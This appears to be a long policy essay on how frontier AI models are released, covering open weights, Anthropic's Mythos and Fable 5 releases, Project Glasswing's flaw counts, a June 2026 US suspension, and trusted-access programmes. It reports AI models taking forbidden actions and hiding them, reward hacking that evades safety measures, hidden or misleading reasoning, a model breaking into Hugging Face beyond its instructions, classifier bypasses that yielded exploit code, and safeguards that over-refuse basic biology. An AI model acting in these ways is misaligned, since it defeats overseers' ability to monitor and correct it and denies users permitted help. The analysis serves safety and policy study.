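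Neither proposal has anyone to enforce it. Licence terms are weak. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit ban. The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The European Union can fine developers that break its rules, including foreign ones that offer their models there, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

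The best remaining points of control are the websites that distribute weights and the companies that run large models for others. Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope could refuse to host a model in the red zone, or check who downloads one in the yellow zone. People could still share copies elsewhere, and restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. Cloud companies have more influence over a model like Kimi K3, because few users own enough chips to run it themselves. That influence is temporary, since Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best models within a year of their release.

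## Releasing a model only to selected users

A developer that never publishes a model's weights has much firmer control over the model than any website or cloud company has over a published one. It can decide which customers may use the model and what each may use it for. In a restricted release, the developer gives only selected users access to the model, or to its full capabilities, under conditions. It can give vetted users the whole model and everyone else nothing, or give everyone a version with some capabilities blocked. Anthropic took the first approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and combined the two in June.

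Vetting fails when an approved user is dishonest or loses control of an account. Blocking fails when someone uses a trick to get past the block, and it also stops some people with harmless purposes. In either case, the developer can close the account or improve the block.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that Anthropic's Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before letting most of its staff use the model, the company spent 24 hours testing whether it might damage the company's own systems, a precaution it hadn't taken with any earlier model. Staff began using the model on 24 February and found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released on 7 April, gives these abilities as the main reason for not offering the model to the public.

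Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, didn't require it to withhold the model from general release. The company judged that these risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would have stayed low even after a general release, though it was very unsure. Anthropic therefore withheld the model based on a judgement about hacking, and customers and rivals had no rule for predicting what it would do with the next one.

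The system card is about 245 pages long and was Anthropic's first for a model it didn't put on general sale. In it, Anthropic reports that its models had on rare occasions taken clearly forbidden actions, and even more rarely appeared to hide them. It also discovered late in testing that it might have underestimated what the models could do. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the best-behaved model it had trained, but also as riskier than earlier ones, partly because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

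Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

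The announcement described some flaws that programmers had already repaired. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. On 2 June, Anthropic added to the project about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

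### How much the defenders fixed

The main argument for Glasswing is that it gives defenders a head start. For this to work, they must find flaws before attackers do and repair them in time. They have been much better at finding flaws than at repairing them.

By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where progress was slower.

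| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic reported without checking them first, because maintainers had asked it to. Many of the reports were recent, and serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. But Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code with their own staff.

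By October the totals were far larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning found about 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of them were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, which would cover about 7% of the total if each patch fixed one flaw. Only 33 organisations supplied the partners' figures, so Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

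In the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity independently examined Anthropic's public record of its open-source scanning. On 2 November the record listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 as the whole project's result. That is too harsh, because the figure leaves out fixes that partners made to their own software, and Mozilla alone made 271. The record also seems incomplete, since Garrity found 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Still, even a count several times higher would be small compared with the nearly 38,000 findings.

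Some of the findings are also wrong. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as minor. These reports are probably worse than ones people have reviewed, because nobody at Anthropic checks them before they go out. One project is also a small sample. But volunteers may stop reading the reports if they have to go through about three false alarms for every minor flaw.

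An attacker can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired, and attackers are becoming more likely to find the same flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because different models increasingly find the same ones. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. The first open-weight model to come close, GLM-5.3, took less than three months. The head start therefore helped large companies that could repair their own products quickly, but it did much less for volunteer-maintained software.

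### Whether the danger was marketing

Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic asked for trust while refusing to release details. Garrity also suspected an "overhyped marketing campaign" and pointed out that attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws he had counted.

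Garrity's figure is weak evidence against the danger. Anthropic had warned about what attackers could do with such a model, but it hadn't given them the model. If defenders fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, the programme has worked as intended.

Independent tests also support the claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance. It was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. But AISI had grouped it with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public in late April, with safeguards. In May, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests, did about as well as Mythos on cyberattack tests. OpenAI hadn't designed that version to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

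Anthropic was right that such models were dangerous, but Schneier's doubt that Mythos was unmatched was justified, at least after the first few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had models of similar ability but made different choices about releasing them. OpenAI trusted its safeguards enough for a general release in April, while Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards.

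### One model, two releases

Anthropic changed its mind about its own safeguards within weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Anthropic said both were the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards removed in Mythos 5.

Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a request appears to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to complete the most dangerous of these requests. Anthropic can remove the safeguards for one subject at a time. It planned to give selected biologists a version that would discuss biology freely but still refuse to help with hacking.

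In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks when nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Outsiders offered rewards for finding weaknesses spent more than 1,000 hours without discovering a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, but AISI made some progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such tricks entirely, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. To help catch them, it required business customers to let it keep their Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, which reduced their privacy somewhat.

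Blocking also has a cost for innocent users. Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but an average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose that security professionals and biologists account for 2% of sessions, and that the safeguards interrupt 80% of theirs and 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is then

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.036

or 3.6%, although the model has become nearly useless to the professionals. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did block most requests about biology and chemistry at first, and admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

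People in other fields lose little by using the public model. Its latest version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and the unblocked version scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access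 After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as obtaining information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known, and argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release one.

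Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the government didn't give details of its concern in its letter.

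The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also said that government researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The new classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Some users soon complained that the model refused basic biology questions.

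Anthropic has since proposed that the industry grade each bypass by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have given both sides a common basis for argument in June. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft it, so developers would largely be writing the standard for judging their own failures.

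The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but that the withdrawal can be crude. An order about foreigners also cut off Americans, and defenders using Mythos 5 lost at least two weeks of their head start. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software had to find a replacement at once.

A state can also use this power for reasons other than safety. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Amazon report is enough to explain the June order, and the Pentagon's label doesn't prove that the order was a punishment. But customers had no published standard or evidence they could use to tell whether it was. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out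 in law.

OpenAI soon delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to a Reuters report cited in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. The company first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities.

### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI had started with broader access. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automatic identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Neowin contrasted the thousands of developers OpenAI was admitting with the few companies that could use Mythos. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access, with examples of how a request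 about a publicly known flaw would be handled at each level.

| Version | Who could use it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Help people check whether they were exposed to the flaw, but not write an attack |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Write a demonstration attack for testing a repair, but not run it on a live system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group protecting critical infrastructure | Also test the attack on live systems that the user had permission to test |

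Verified defenders still couldn't use GPT-5.5 to steal passwords, spread malicious software or break into other people's systems. Those with the most permissive access also had to use phishing-resistant logins.

The same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the target. An identity check establishes who the user is, but not whether they have permission to attack a particular machine. OpenAI therefore combines identity checks with monitoring and limits on approved uses.

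Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. In October it merged Glasswing into a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers: defence, authorised test attacks, and work on systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic says independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the first tier. The company and the American government jointly vet members of the third.

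OpenAI at first released GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest hacking model, to only a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). The model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI trained it partly on a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, to try to stop it from exceeding its instructions in the same way.

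### Who gets access

Restricted release lets a private company decide which defenders are well equipped. Anthropic's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies whose smaller competitors did not get Mythos. HaystackID pointed out that defenders outside the programme faced the same threat without the tool. The Vanguard USA cites similar complaints from researchers on OpenAI's defensive tier. They say its limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

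Starting with large organisations makes sense because repairing widely used software protects the most people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a better reason for admitting large organisations first than for letting Anthropic alone decide whom to admit. In April the company suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. So far the American government has taken a larger role instead, which does little to reassure a foreign power company that needs that government's approval.

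Admitting more users would make the programme fairer but harder to secure. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reports that someone had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside supplier. Suppose that each approved organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an intruder use its account. The chance of at least one intrusion is then

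1 − 0.99^n

where n is the number of organisations. That is about 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands will eventually need access to the best defensive tools, and at that scale intrusions would be routine. Anthropic could close a stolen account once it noticed the intruder, so each one would do far less harm than a leak of the weights.

A developer can also give people the model's results without letting them talk to it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to write an attack. This is probably the best compromise so far for ordinary defenders. However, an attacker could submit somebody else's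 code and learn its flaws, and the product doesn't suit researchers who need to ask the model open-ended questions.

### Models that stay inside the company

The most restrictive option is for a company to keep a model for its own staff, who may use it to write code, do research and build the next model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

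Mills's sources gave two main reasons. The first is that developers improve models by rewarding them for success at tasks, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include evading safety measures. The second is that researchers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version. Some employees thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

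The sources are anonymous, and the article can't show how common their views are among employees. Outsiders can't test models they have never seen. But the account fits what Anthropic had already published about Mythos Preview, and neither company contradicted it in its response. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

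Anthropic is right that withholding a model stops outsiders from misusing it but does nothing about what the model might do by itself. Inside the company, it may have access to code, computers and confidential data that no customer could give it. That is why Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before most of its own staff could use it, weeks before the question of selling it arose. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased model that OpenAI was only testing.

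Secrecy can make some of these risks worse. When a company uses a model only internally, no customers or independent researchers can report faults that its staff missed. Thieves would still want the weights, and a few companies would have even more power if they alone could use the best AI.

Some people Mills spoke to favour keeping the best models inside the companies and offering outsiders only products built on them, an arrangement similar to Claude Security, which is built on Mythos 5. Researchers quoted in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* warn that internal testing and use would still be risky. To reduce those risks, a company has to act before it decides who gets access. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security, so that protections would be in place before the model existed and could be stolen or escape the company's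 control.
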